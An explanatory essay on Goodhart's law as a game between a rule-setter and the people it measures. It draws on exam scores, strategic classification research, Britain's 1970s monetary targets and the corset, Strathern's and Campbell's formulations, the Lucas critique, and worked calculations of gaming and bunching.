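# Goodhart's law as a game: what happens to a measure when rewards are attached to it

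## A measure, a reward and someone who responds

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people's rewards depend on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and people now apply it to school exams, credit scores, search rankings and hospital statistics. Economists and computer scientists have since modeled it as a game, meaning a situation where one party's best move depends on what another party does. One side sets a rule that attaches a reward to a number, and the other side knows the rule and can influence the number.

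For example, an education ministry gives a mathematics exam to a sample of seventeen-year-olds to find out how much they have learned. The results have no consequences for the pupils. The scores turn out to follow learning closely, so a university starts using the same exam to decide which applicants to admit.

The exam score is the *measure*, written x, an observed number on which a decision depends. Learning is the *goal*, which the measure is meant to reflect. The university is the *designer*, whoever sets the rule that turns the measure into a reward or a penalty. Each pupil is a *responder*, a person or organisation that is measured, knows the rule and acts on it. The *weight*, written β (beta), is the reward for one more point on the measure, here the priority for a place that a pupil gains with each extra mark. While the ministry was only studying pupils, β was zero. β is high if the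 university looks only at the exam, and lower if it also holds interviews and reads school reports.

The university would reward learning itself if it could observe it. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) starts from this difficulty. The quantity an evaluator cares about is hidden or hard to measure accurately, so the rule has to use a proxy, and a pupil can raise the proxy in more than one way.

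Other cases have the same structure. The model used here comes from *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021), which applies it to a search engine that ranks websites whose owners can adjust their text and metadata, a sales platform whose sellers can pay for fake reviews, and a college that reads test scores.

### The order of moves

The game runs in four steps.

1. The designer gathers data while nothing depends on the measure.
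2. The designer announces a rule, with a weight above zero, on the strength of those data.
3. The responders see what a higher score would bring them, and change their scores.
4. The designer reads the new scores and decides.

A designer goes wrong by reading the scores of step 4 as if they were the scores of step 1. Frankel and Kartik call such a designer naive. The university, for example, has found that a pupil with 70 marks knows a certain amount of mathematics, and it still believes this of every pupil with 70 marks after giving pupils a reason to reach that score by other means. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) uses the same timing, with clean data at the start and people who later manipulate their data at a cost. The law is named after the paper's second author. A more alert designer can collect new data after step 4, revise the rule and announce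 it again, but the responders then adjust again.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) formalizes the middle steps as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant reads the rule and may alter the features that Jury will see, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. If the rule would reject Contestant, Contestant finds the lowest-cost change that would bring acceptance, makes it if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. This is Contestant's *best response*, the action that leaves a responder best off, after costs, given the rule. Jury scores a point only if its decision is correct for Contestant as they were before the change.

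One example is the number of books in a pupil's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. A school could use this number to choose whom to admit, but books are cheap, and parents who know how the school chooses can buy many that nobody reads without breaking any rules. The number predicted success well in the old data because nobody yet had a reason to buy books just to raise it.

*Informativeness* is how well the measure predicts the goal among the people the designer is judging. Frankel and Kartik use the square of the correlation between the measure and the goal. At 0, a straight-line prediction from the score is no better than guessing the average, and at 1 the prediction is exact. The five pupils below are invented. Their learning is given on the same scale as their exam scores, and none of them learns more mathematics between the two sittings.

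| Pupil | Learning | Score when nothing depends on it | Score when places depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 50 | 62 |
| Ben | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| Dev | 65 | 65 | 71 |
| Ella | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| *Average* | *60* | *60* | *71* |
| *Informativeness* | | *1* | *0.45* |

The average score has risen by 11 points, but the pupils know no more than they did before. A university with two places would have admitted Ella and Dev on the first set of scores. On the second set, it admits Chloe and Ella and rejects Dev, who knows more than Chloe. The ranking is less accurate because the gains were uneven, ranging from 2 points for Ben to 25 for Chloe. If all five pupils had gained exactly 11 points, the ranking would be as accurate as before, and the university could subtract 11 from each score to recover the original.

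### Gaming and improvement

The pupils in the table gained their points by *gaming*, which means raising the measure without advancing the goal. They might have learned to eliminate wrong options in multiple-choice questions, memorised the form examiners prefer for a proof, or copied. *Improvement* means raising the measure by advancing the goal, as when a pupil scores higher because she has studied and learned more algebra. This definition of gaming includes cheating, whereas Hardt and colleagues use the word only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules.

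*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement from gaming by cause and effect. A response to the rule is improvement if it causes a positive change in the target itself, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the target. Telling which one has occurred means answering a counterfactual question that a list of scores can't answer: what would this pupil have known if she had changed her features in this way?

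The designer has trouble because both kinds of effort raise the score. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or look up homework answers online. Studying raises both the test score and the homework score, while each kind of cheating raises only one of them. The test score depends on the effort spent studying plus the effort spent cheating, each multiplied by how efficiently it produces marks. A teacher who sees only the test score can't tell how much each kind of effort contributed. Dev's 71 is the same whether he got the last six marks by learning trigonometry or by using a crib sheet.

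Some real forms of test preparation are also hard to classify. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds. Supporters of high-stakes exams hope for three of them, in which teachers work more effectively, teach more, or work harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating, and reasonable people could disagree about where in that list students stop learning.

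Whether a responder games the measure or improves depends largely on what each costs. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) follows the usual assumption in this literature that gaming costs less. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm accepts everyone above a cut-off, and people choose between manipulation, which costs less but may fail, and improvement, which costs more but is certain to work. People close to the cut-off choose manipulation in every version of the model. If improvement is costly enough, everyone who responds at all chooses manipulation. Moving the cut-off changes where people switch from one action to the other, but the overall pattern depends only on how costly and effective the two actions are.

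To check whether higher scores reflect more learning, researchers often use a second test that covers similar material but carries no reward. If pupils have learned more, their scores on both should rise. In Texas, the pass rate on the 10th-grade exam, which pupils also had to pass to graduate, rose from 57 to 78 percent between 1994 and 2000. Education Next (2022), an education policy magazine, reports alongside these figures that scores on high-stakes tests often rise dramatically, while scores on low-stakes tests with similar content rise slightly or not at all. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) found the same pattern in Chicago's public schools. Gains on the high-stakes exam came largely from test-specific skills and pupils' effort, and no comparable gains appeared on a low-stakes state exam. Teachers responded too, moving time away from science and social studies,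 where less was at stake, and placing more pupils in special education.

### Natural level and gaming ability

Two numbers describe each responder in the model. The *natural level*, η (eta), is the score that the responder would have if nothing depended on it. *Gaming ability*, γ (gamma), is how cheaply the responder can raise the measure without advancing the goal. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, call the first of these the natural action. The observed score is then

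x = η + βγ

A pupil's score is the natural level plus a boost, which is the weight on the exam multiplied by the pupil's gaming ability. The equation follows if the pupil weighs the reward for each extra point against a cost that grows faster the further the score moves from its natural level. Frankel and Kartik also include a multiplier, m, for how easily everybody can manipulate the measure. Here m equals 1.

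Chloe's natural level is 60 and her gaming ability is 25. With a weight of 1, she scores 60 + 1 × 25 = 85. If the university gave half the weight to an interview, β would be 0.5, and she would game the measure half as much and score 72.5. With a weight of zero, she would score 60. Ben's gaming ability is 2, so the weight makes almost no difference to his score.

A high γ can reflect things other than cunning. Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides with the same title as their paper, say that γ can stand for skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better outcome or willingness to cheat. In college admissions, it also covers the support a pupil has when "studying to the test". Frankel and Kartik expect γ and η to be positively correlated there, since a well-off family helps with both school preparation and test preparation. In the table the two are unrelated, which keeps the arithmetic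 simple but is probably unrealistic.

The equation leaves out improvement, so every point above the natural level counts as gaming. The designer wants to know only η. Frankel and Kartik make these assumptions to isolate the loss of information. If the exam also led pupils to learn, the model would need another term, and the goal would then move with the score.

The natural level also reflects more than ability, because a score with nothing at stake depends on whether the pupil tries. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017) gave 25 mathematics questions to pupils in the United States and Shanghai. Just before the test, some of the Americans received 25 one-dollar bills and were told they would lose one for each question they got wrong or left blank. Some of the pupils in Shanghai got a similar offer in local money. Although nobody had time to learn anything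 or practise tricks, the Americans' scores rose by about one and a half questions. The scores in Shanghai hardly changed.

*Differential performance in high vs. low stakes tests* (Schlosser, Neeman and Attali, 2019) compares the same people's scores with and without stakes. Volunteers who had just taken the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate study, sat one more section that did not count towards their result. On the quantitative part, men's scores fell by 11.6 percentile points and women's by 7.1, so the men's lead shrank from about 15 points to 11. Tiredness may explain some of the fall, since everyone took the section without stakes second, but it explains less well why men's scores fell further than women's. The researchers attribute that difference partly to lower effort.

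Extra effort on the day of the exam doesn't fit the model well. It raises the score and teaches the pupil nothing, so by the definitions above it belongs in βγ, though nobody would ordinarily call it gaming. It may even make the exam a better measure. Gneezy and colleagues argue that getting unmotivated pupils to try gives a truer comparison of what pupils can do. The problem doesn't arise for the five invented pupils because their natural level is defined to equal their learning. For real pupils that is an assumption, and how far a reward spoils a measure depends a good deal on whether it holds.

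The equation leaves three questions open: how the whole set of scores moves when β rises, which responders benefit, and whether x still carries any information about the goal after everybody has responded. *Muddled Information* answers the last in outline. As the stakes rise, scores carry more information about gaming ability and less about the natural level. Few exams have higher stakes than admission tests, yet Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, citing the University of California's Academic Senate, note that scores on these tests still predict how students will do, even after allowing for their school grades.

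## What Goodhart said in 1975 and how Strathern changed it

Goodhart's law was originally about money, and the game described above came later. In 1975 Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England, where he was interested in the quantity of money in the British economy. He had helped to show that this quantity had a stable relationship with national income. The relationship broke down in 1972 and 1973, and the law began as his comment on failures of this kind.

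### An equation for money

In the late 1960s Britain was borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which set a ceiling on credit as a condition of its loans. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, a memoir, explains how the IMF arrived at the ceiling. It agreed a forecast for output, prices and trade with the borrowing country, which gave a figure for national income. A *demand-for-money function*, an equation that predicts how much money people will hold, then turned that figure into a limit on credit. In simplified form the equation is

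M = a + bY − cr

Here M is the money people hold, Y is national income at current prices, and r is the interest rate on other assets. People hold more money when their incomes rise and less when other assets pay better. Economists estimate a, b and c from past data, and the ceiling makes sense only if these three numbers stay the same.

Many British economists doubted that they would. The Radcliffe Report, an official inquiry of 1959, had denied that money and income had a stable relationship. The Bank asked Goodhart to test this, and in 1970 he and Andrew Crockett reported that the relationship was quite stable. It held for both M1, cash plus deposits that customers can withdraw at once, and M3, which adds deposits that earn interest.

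The result suited the Bank, which wanted to scrap its direct limits on bank lending. Banks had been under such limits more or less continuously since 1939, and borrowers increasingly went to other lenders. If people reliably held less money when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The Treasury feared that lending would surge but gave way after long discussions. The reform, called Competition and Credit Control, took effect in September 1971.

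The Bank of England made M3 its main guide. M1 was stable too, so stability can't have decided the choice. Goodhart says the reason was practical, since officials could trace a change in M3 to the kinds of credit behind it. The Bank's *Setting monetary objectives* likewise attributes the preference for broad money to the wish to fit monetary and fiscal figures into one framework.

### What the banks did

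In the two years to September 1973, M3 grew by about 26 percent a year and M1 by about 10 percent. These figures come from *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by Gordon Richardson, then governor of the Bank of England.

Banks took back business that the old limits had driven to other lenders. A loan that moves from a finance company to a bank can raise M3 even if nobody borrows more in total. Banks also began to lend first and then raise any money they lacked in the wholesale market, where companies and institutions deposit large sums. The major banks were competing hard for market share, and they offered high interest rates to attract these deposits.

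Some companies then found it profitable to borrow from their banks and lend the money on in the wholesale market. Goodhart calls this "round-tripping" and is less certain than Richardson that it was profitable. If a company borrows £1 million from one bank and deposits it at another, M3 rises by £1 million although the company has bought nothing.

High deposit rates also undermined the reasoning behind the reform. People choosing between a deposit and another asset look at the gap between the two interest rates. In an invented example, other assets pay 8 percent and deposits pay 4, a gap of 4 points. The Bank pushes rates up until other assets pay 13 percent, but banks respond by paying 12 percent on deposits. The gap narrows to 1 point, which makes deposits more attractive, yet the equation above predicts that people will hold fewer of them. The Bank did raise its minimum lending rate from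 7.5 to 13 percent in the second half of 1973, and Richardson said that the growth of broad money had come to depend more on gaps between rates than on their average level. M1, which mostly excluded wholesale deposits, continued to match its equation's predictions, and its growth slowed as rates rose.

Goodhart's critics had a simpler explanation: the authorities had let too much money into the economy. M3 had surged before inflation did, and had also fallen back first. Nearly all British monetarists, the economists who saw money growth as the main cause of inflation, took this as proof that M3 was the measure policymakers should watch. Goodhart accepts that policy was far too weak. So M3 may have been a good predictor of inflation in the same years that its equation broke down. Richardson's lecture supports Goodhart's account of the banks, but it is not independent evidence, because Goodhart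 helped shape it. He recalls that Richardson's speeches on monetary targets, including this one, usually went through many drafts, partly to reconcile Goodhart's views with those of a colleague, Christopher Dow.

The banks wanted customers and the companies wanted to profit from the difference between two interest rates, and M3 rose as a side effect. This was not gaming in the sense used for the exam, because no bank was rewarded or penalized according to the national total of M3. The weight β on that measure was therefore zero for every bank.

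### The footnote and the evidence for it

Goodhart made his remark in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. In the paper, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), he calls the experience of running the 1971 system "troublesome and at times unhappy". By then, equations for money had gone wrong in most developed countries. He noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money, or monetary aggregate, that the central bank preferred.

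Goodhart stated "Goodhart's Law" in a footnote. He wrote that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. In the version in his memoir, a government relies on the regularity, and the words "tend to" are missing.

In *Goodhart's law*, his entry for the Elgar *Encyclopedia of Central Banking*, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The second edition also has an entry by Goodhart (2025). In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for this line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

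The observation behind the line is hard to check. Goodhart gives no country-by-country figures in the memoir or the encyclopedia entry, and the dates fit poorly with his claim in the entry that the breakdowns were most extreme for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, dates the first published targets to late 1974 in West Germany, 1975 in the United States, Switzerland and Canada, and July 1976 in Britain. The equations went wrong between 1972 and 1974, and a published target can't cause a breakdown that comes before it. In the memoir Goodhart writes instead of each central bank's "preferred monetary indicator". This fits the dates better, but people have no reason to change an indicator that officials only watch.

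Britain is also a poor example of the general pattern. Goodhart's entry describes countries choosing the aggregate that had shown the most stable link to income. Hotson, who worked in Goodhart's group at the Bank in the late 1970s, recalls that officials knew from the start that they had no equation for M3 that they could use for policy. An internal note of 1977 confirmed that no simple one could be found, while M1 still had a reasonably stable equation. The government targeted M3 anyway, Hotson argues, because the target restrained public borrowing and so helped to "shackle the state's spending bureaucracies". If he is right, M3 no longer had a stable relationship that could break down when Britain announced a target.

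### The corset

The *corset*, which the Bank introduced at the end of 1973, limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits. It is much closer to the exam game because it gave banks a reason to care about a number they could influence. The government wanted slower money growth without any further rise in interest rates. Goodhart wrote the note that set out the options, and the Bank adopted the corset, the one he preferred.

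Banks were expected to offer less interest on new deposits, and M3 growth did slow quickly. Goodhart thinks the corset worked rather well at first. Richardson was more cautious and said it was hard to separate the scheme's effect from that of other causes.

The authorities brought the corset back in 1976, and this time banks were better prepared. They moved business outside the limit through what Goodhart calls the "bill leak" (a bill is a short-term debt that its holder can sell). When the Bank removed the corset in the summer of 1980, Goodhart and his colleagues expected M3 to rise by a little over 2 percent in June as business returned to the banks. It rose by nearly 5 percent. M3 had been understating the business that banks arranged, and by more than officials who knew about the leak had estimated.

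The banks gamed the measure by holding it down without cutting back the activity that the Bank wanted to restrain, whereas a pupil games an exam by raising the score without learning more.

In 1980 the Conservative government made a target for M3 the centrepiece of its financial strategy. The Bank had warned that M3's link with national income was not reliable enough "for the weight being placed upon it". M3 kept growing fast in the early 1980s, but incomes did not surge and inflation fell at about the rate the government wanted. These years are stronger evidence against using M3 as a guide than 1972 and 1973, when inflation did at least follow M3's growth.

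### Authorities who want to succeed

Goodhart later argued in *Goodhart’s law* that once authorities have set a target, they often want to show that they have met it. To do so, they can change their own behaviour or ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

Goodhart returned to the point in an interview with two former banking supervisors, *Andrea Enria and Pedro Duarte Neves in conversation with Charles Goodhart* (2025). Enria gave the example of a bank's solvency ratio, which depends partly on the bank's own models of how risky its assets are. Goodhart agreed with him that a supervisor who wants the ratio to look healthy can be lax in checking those models.

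The university in the exam example wants to find the pupils who know the most mathematics, so it loses when the scores are misleading. But a supervisor who has promised healthy banks may gain from a misleading ratio, at least until a bank fails. A designer in that position has little reason to correct the measure.

The strategic reading of Goodhart's law therefore developed partly after 1975. Goodhart's original remark was about equations that failed when central banks relied on them, and he did not derive it from a theory of how people respond to rewards. He has since described both regulators and the regulated as acting on incentives. His model with Hennessy, in which people manipulate their data at a cost, appeared 48 years after the Sydney conference. He had direct experience of such behaviour from the corset, but in his own accounts he bases the law on the equations for money.

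### From Hoskin to Strathern

In a 1996 book chapter on the history of accountability, Keith Hoskin stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited that chapter in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the inspection of British universities, and gave the law the wording that most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

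Goodhart wrote about a regularity, a link between two quantities such as money and income, while Hoskin and Strathern wrote about a measure, a single number that stands for something else. The new wording also drops Goodhart's "tend to", so it reads as a rule without exceptions, and critics such as the writer Dan Davies have objected to it.

Strathern's example was the upper-second degree, or 2.1, the class just below a first at British universities. A 2.1 helps employers choose between graduates when only some of them get one. The more everybody expects to get one, the less employers can learn from it about any particular graduate.

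This can happen without any gaming. Suppose the five pupils from the exam example receive a certificate if they score at least 60. With nothing at stake, Chloe, Dev and Ella get it, but Ana and Ben, who score 50 and 55, do not. Now suppose all five study harder and each gains 11 points by learning more mathematics. Ana then has 61 and Ben has 66, so everybody gets the certificate. Anyone who holds one still knows a certain amount of mathematics, but the certificate no longer separates Ana from Ella, although their marks would.

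Strathern placed the example in a longer history of examinations at Cambridge. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*, a blog post that quotes the paper at length, includes a passage on a 1792 proposal to mark every answer with a number so that examiners could rank the candidates. Strathern argued that once people could measure performance this way, they could also set targets for it. Two centuries later, the universities were themselves being examined. Teaching inspectors looked at each department's procedures more than at what its students knew, and research assessors gave credit for a good "research culture". Strathern compared this to giving candidates marks for bringing their pencils.

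Strathern's letter *Missing the target*, published in Times Higher Education the same year (1997), comes closer to the game. Replying to a proposal for new indicators of teaching and research, she warned that universities would pour resources into performing well on the targets. She objected that this work would be neither teaching nor research. The loss of information in the 2.1 example does not depend on such a response.

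Strathern's sentence now often circulates under Goodhart's name. *Misleading metrics*, a journal editorial about research management, attributes it to Goodhart in 1975 and compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison doesn't suit the exam, because the education ministry's test disturbed nothing and the trouble started when a university attached places to the scores. In the 2025 interview, Duarte Neves put much the same sentence to Goodhart as "the famous Goodhart's law", and Goodhart answered without correcting him. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) suggest in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that people have used the term so broadly that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

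### Three claims under one name

The law is ambiguous partly because people use it for three different claims: that a regularity breaks down, that a measure can no longer be used to tell people apart, and that an activity suffers because it is judged by a number. Each can be true when the others are false.

When every pupil gains the same 11 points through exam technique, marks no longer correspond to the same level of knowledge as before, but they still rank pupils accurately. The certificate is the reverse case, because it still means the same thing but no longer distinguishes between pupils. A school can also drop science lessons to make room for mathematics, as teachers did to some extent in Chicago. The mathematics scores may still be accurate and rank pupils correctly while their education as a whole gets worse.

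Some regularities survive official pressure intact. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who gives the example of handwashing and infectious disease. Governments required food workers to wash their hands and had schools teach the habit, and places with more handwashing still had less disease. Handwashing prevents infection whatever people's reasons for doing it. Smith concludes that Goodhart's sentence is false if it applies to every regularity.

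Two other statements from the 1970s often appear alongside Goodhart's and Strathern's.

| Statement | What changes | When or why |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart (1975) | A statistical regularity tends to break down | The authorities use it for control |
| Lucas (1976) | The equations of an economic model change | People make different decisions under a new policy |
| Campbell (1976) | An indicator and the activity behind it both become corrupt | Officials rely more heavily on the indicator |
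| Strathern (1997) | A measure stops being a good one | It becomes a target |

### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, stated his law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it is supposed to track.

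One of Campbell's examples, which the article *Campbell's Law* repeats, illustrates both parts of the law. Suppose a city judges its police by the proportion of crimes they solve. Officers can leave a complaint out of the records, or wait to record it until they have solved the case, which makes the figure wrong even though the police may be doing the same work as before. Officers can also press a suspect to confess to crimes that somebody else committed, in exchange for a plea bargain. This makes the figure wrong too, and it damages the justice system, because the police stop looking for whoever committed them.

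Campbell therefore makes a claim about harm that is missing from Goodhart's remark and from the 2.1 example. He also says that corruption grows as decisions depend more on the indicator, which in the exam game means as β rises, whereas Strathern's wording distinguishes only between before and after a measure becomes a target.

In "There ought to be a law!" (2018), Jeff Rodamar argued that Campbell's formulation came before Goodhart's. A short online summary of the case, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, lists talks Campbell gave in May and October 1974, and earlier versions of the idea from about 1969. The title page of Campbell's paper supports the May date with a note that he presented a version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, on 5–10 May 1974, fourteen months before the meeting in Sydney. The note alone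 doesn't establish that this version contained the sentence now known as Campbell's law.

In *Reforms as experiments*, Campbell (1969) wrote that administrators who have publicly backed a reform have an interest in controlling what people learn about its results, and that vague evidence protects them if the reform fails. Goodhart's later remarks about authorities who want to claim success are similar. Campbell had thus described the designer's conflict of interest six years before the Sydney conference. On the dates, Rodamar has a good case for Campbell as the first to warn that using an indicator corrupts it, but Campbell was not writing about the stability of equations for money.

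According to the online summary, both men may have been reacting to decades of government by numerical target, whose failures had become visible by the 1970s. This explanation is plausible but, by the summary's own account, may be impossible to test, since anyone can say that the time was ripe for any simultaneous discovery.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas published his critique of econometric models, which are sets of equations that economists fit to past data and use to forecast the effects of a policy. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reproduces his conclusion. The equations describe the decisions people make when they are doing the best they can for themselves. Because the best decision depends on the circumstances, including government policy, a change of policy changes people's decisions, and with them the equations.

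A forecaster who puts a new policy into equations estimated under the old one will get a wrong answer, as happened with the 1971 reform. Goodhart and Crockett estimated their equation from years in which the authorities limited bank lending. Officials then used it to predict what would happen without the limits. Removing them gave banks new reasons to compete for deposits, so the prediction could have failed even if nobody was gaming M3.

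Lucas gives a reason for the breakdown, which Goodhart's footnote did not. Goodhart writes in his encyclopedia entry that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique. In the 2025 interview he calls the law "slightly wider", because Lucas considered only the people subject to a policy and left out the authorities' wish to look successful.

The critique is also more exact about what goes wrong. Lucas wrote that the equations change systematically, which is a weaker claim than saying they collapse. In the exam example, the link between score and learning changes for each pupil but still exists. A university that knew every pupil's gaming ability could work out from the scores what each had learned, but it sees only the scores.

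## How a reward shifts the scores

Lucas argued that people choose what is best for them under the policy they face. In the exam game, a short calculation gives that choice, which leads to the equation x = η + βγ.

### How many points to add

Suppose a pupil can add *a* points to her score by gaming. Each point earns her β, so *a* points earn her βa. They also cost her something, such as time, tutoring fees or the risk of getting caught. The model sets this cost at a²/(2γ), in the same units as the reward. Because *a* is squared, adding twice as many points costs four times as much. A higher gaming ability γ makes any number of points cheaper. Her net gain is

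βa − a²/(2γ)

and she picks the *a* that makes it as large as possible.

Chloe's gaming ability is 25, so *a* points cost her a²/50. The weight is 1, so each point earns her 1. The first point costs 0.02, and each further point costs 0.04 more than the one before. The 25th costs 0.98 and the 26th would cost 1.02, so she stops at 25.

The same reasoning works for any β and γ. The *marginal reward*, what a little more gaming earns per point, is always β. The *marginal cost*, what a little more gaming costs per point, is a/γ once the pupil has added *a* points. As long as a/γ is below β, she gains by adding a bit more, and if a/γ is above β, she would have done better to add less. Her best choice is where the two are equal:

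a/γ = β, so a = βγ

The number of points a pupil adds does not depend on her natural level η, because each point earns the same reward wherever she starts, and the effort depends only on how many points she adds. Two pupils with the same gaming ability therefore add the same number of points, even if one has a natural level of 50 and the other 70.

At her best choice, the pupil earns β²γ and gives up half of that, β²γ/2. Chloe earns 25 and gives up 12.5. Doubling the weight β would double the points a pupil adds and quadruple what she gives up to add them.

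### When everybody responds alike

Hennessy and Goodhart use this kind of response to study predictions. A lender, for example, wants to know how reliably people will repay. It has data on past borrowers, who had no reason to alter their scores, and fits a straight line that predicts repayment from the score. It then publishes the line and applies it to new borrowers, who want as high a prediction as possible because it gets them a cheaper loan.

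The slope of the line, β, is the amount by which one more point on the score raises the prediction. It is also the reward for that point, since borrowers care about the prediction.

Suppose β is 0.5 and every borrower has a gaming ability of 1. Each borrower then adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points to their score. The lender multiplies the score by 0.5, so every prediction comes out 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 too high. This is the *Goodhart bias*, the prediction error caused by responders changing their scores after the rule is announced. Each borrower gives up 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to add those points.

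In general the bias is β²γ, and if the lender uses several measures, each one adds its own bias. These biases don't cancel out, because they all make the prediction too high. This is true even if a measure counts against borrowers, as the number of missed payments might, because borrowers then push it down.

A uniform shift loses no information, as with pupils who all gain the same 11 marks, and the lender can correct it by subtracting 0.25 from every prediction. A designer who sees only that the average has risen can't tell whether the measure has become less informative.

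An uncorrected shift leads to bad decisions under some lending rules but not others. A lender that has money for a hundred loans and gives them to the applicants with the highest predictions will choose the same people as before. A lender that accepts everybody above a fixed predicted level will accept some people whose honest prediction was up to 0.25 below it.

The correction does nothing about the cost of gaming. The table compares a borrower's position with what it would be if nobody gamed.

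| Situation | Change in prediction | Cost of gaming | Net result for the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody games, lender makes no correction | +0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
| Everybody games, lender subtracts 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| One borrower stops, lender still subtracts 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

Once the lender corrects for gaming, borrowers gain nothing from it, but any borrower who stops alone is worse off, because the lender subtracts 0.25 from honest scores too. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium, one that wastes effort but that nobody can improve by acting alone. The lender has no reason to change it either, since its predictions are accurate. For one common method of fitting the line, they show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy chooses larger weights than a planner who also counts the effort wasted on gaming.

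These figures assume that the cost of gaming grows with the square of the points added. Hennessy and Goodhart also allow the cost to grow faster. The next table keeps β at 0.5 but varies the exponent in the cost formula, which is a²/2 in the first row, a³/3 in the second and a¹¹/11 in the third.

| Power | Points each borrower adds | Goodhart bias | Cost per borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
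| 3 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.118 |
| 11 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.042 |

As the power rises, the first point comes to cost almost nothing and anything beyond it costs a great deal, so everybody adds close to one point whatever the weight is. Reducing the weight then hardly discourages gaming, but it still reduces the bias because the lender multiplies the extra point by a smaller number. Halving the weight cuts the bias to a quarter when the power is 2, but only to about half when the power is very high. A designer therefore needs to know how quickly the cost of gaming rises to predict what a lower weight would achieve.

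### When larger scores are easier to inflate

So far, adding a point has been equally hard whether the true score was high or low. Hennessy and Goodhart suggest that this is often wrong for financial statements, where the difficulty may depend on the size of the change relative to the true figure. It is probably easier to add a false £1 million to a profit of £100 million without being noticed than to a profit of £2 million.

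To allow for this, they make a given change less costly for responders with a higher true score. With a power of 2, the cost is a²/(2γη) and the best choice is a = βγη. With β at 0.5 and γ at 1, every company now inflates its score by half. The table shows three invented companies under both kinds of cost and assumes that the correct prediction is half the natural level.

| Natural level | Correct prediction | Score, cost unrelated to size | Prediction | Score, cost relative to size | Prediction |
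|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 9 | 4.5 |

When cost is unrelated to size, the average rises from 4 to 4.5 and the gap between the top and bottom companies stays at 4. When cost is relative to size, the average rises to 6 and the gap widens to 6. The largest company then gains the most points, even though all three are equally good at gaming.

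Subtracting a fixed amount no longer corrects the predictions. Those in the last column are too high by 1 on average, but taking 1 off each would leave the smallest company with 0.5 instead of 1 and the largest with 3.5 instead of 3. The lender needs a flatter line. Companies would respond less to a flatter line, so the lender has to work out the slope and the response together. Hennessy and Goodhart give a procedure for this.

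Even in this case the scores lose no information, because every score is 1.5 times the natural level and a lender that knows this can divide by 1.5. The wider spread is not evidence that companies have become more different from one another. Both cases assume that all responders have the same gaming ability. If they didn't, no single correction would be right for all of them.

### Rules with a cut-off

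Many rules give people the full reward on one side of a line and nothing on the other. Examples include a pass mark, an income limit for a benefit and a minimum credit score. Hardt and colleagues analyse rules of this kind in the game between Jury and Contestant, where moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant.

Suppose the university accepts everybody with at least 70 marks, and each extra mark reduces any pupil's payoff by 0.25. Gaining eight marks would reduce it by 2, which is the value of acceptance. A pupil who is up to seven marks short will therefore raise her score to exactly 70, and a pupil who is eight or more short will not raise hers at all. Nobody adds marks beyond 70, because they bring no further reward.

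Of the five pupils, only Dev changes his score. He would have had 65, and he gives up 1.25 to gain the missing five marks and earn a reward worth 2. Chloe would have had 60, so she would have to give up 2.5 for the same reward. Ana and Ben are even further below the cut-off, and Ella already has the required 70. With a cut-off, whether a pupil games at all depends on her natural level, which had no effect on how much she gamed when every point earned the same reward.

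In a large group of such pupils, nobody would score between 63 and 69, and unusually many would score exactly 70. Economists call this *bunching*. It destroys information even when everybody is equally good at gaming. Dev and Ella now both have 70, and the university cannot tell from the marks that one of them would have scored 65.

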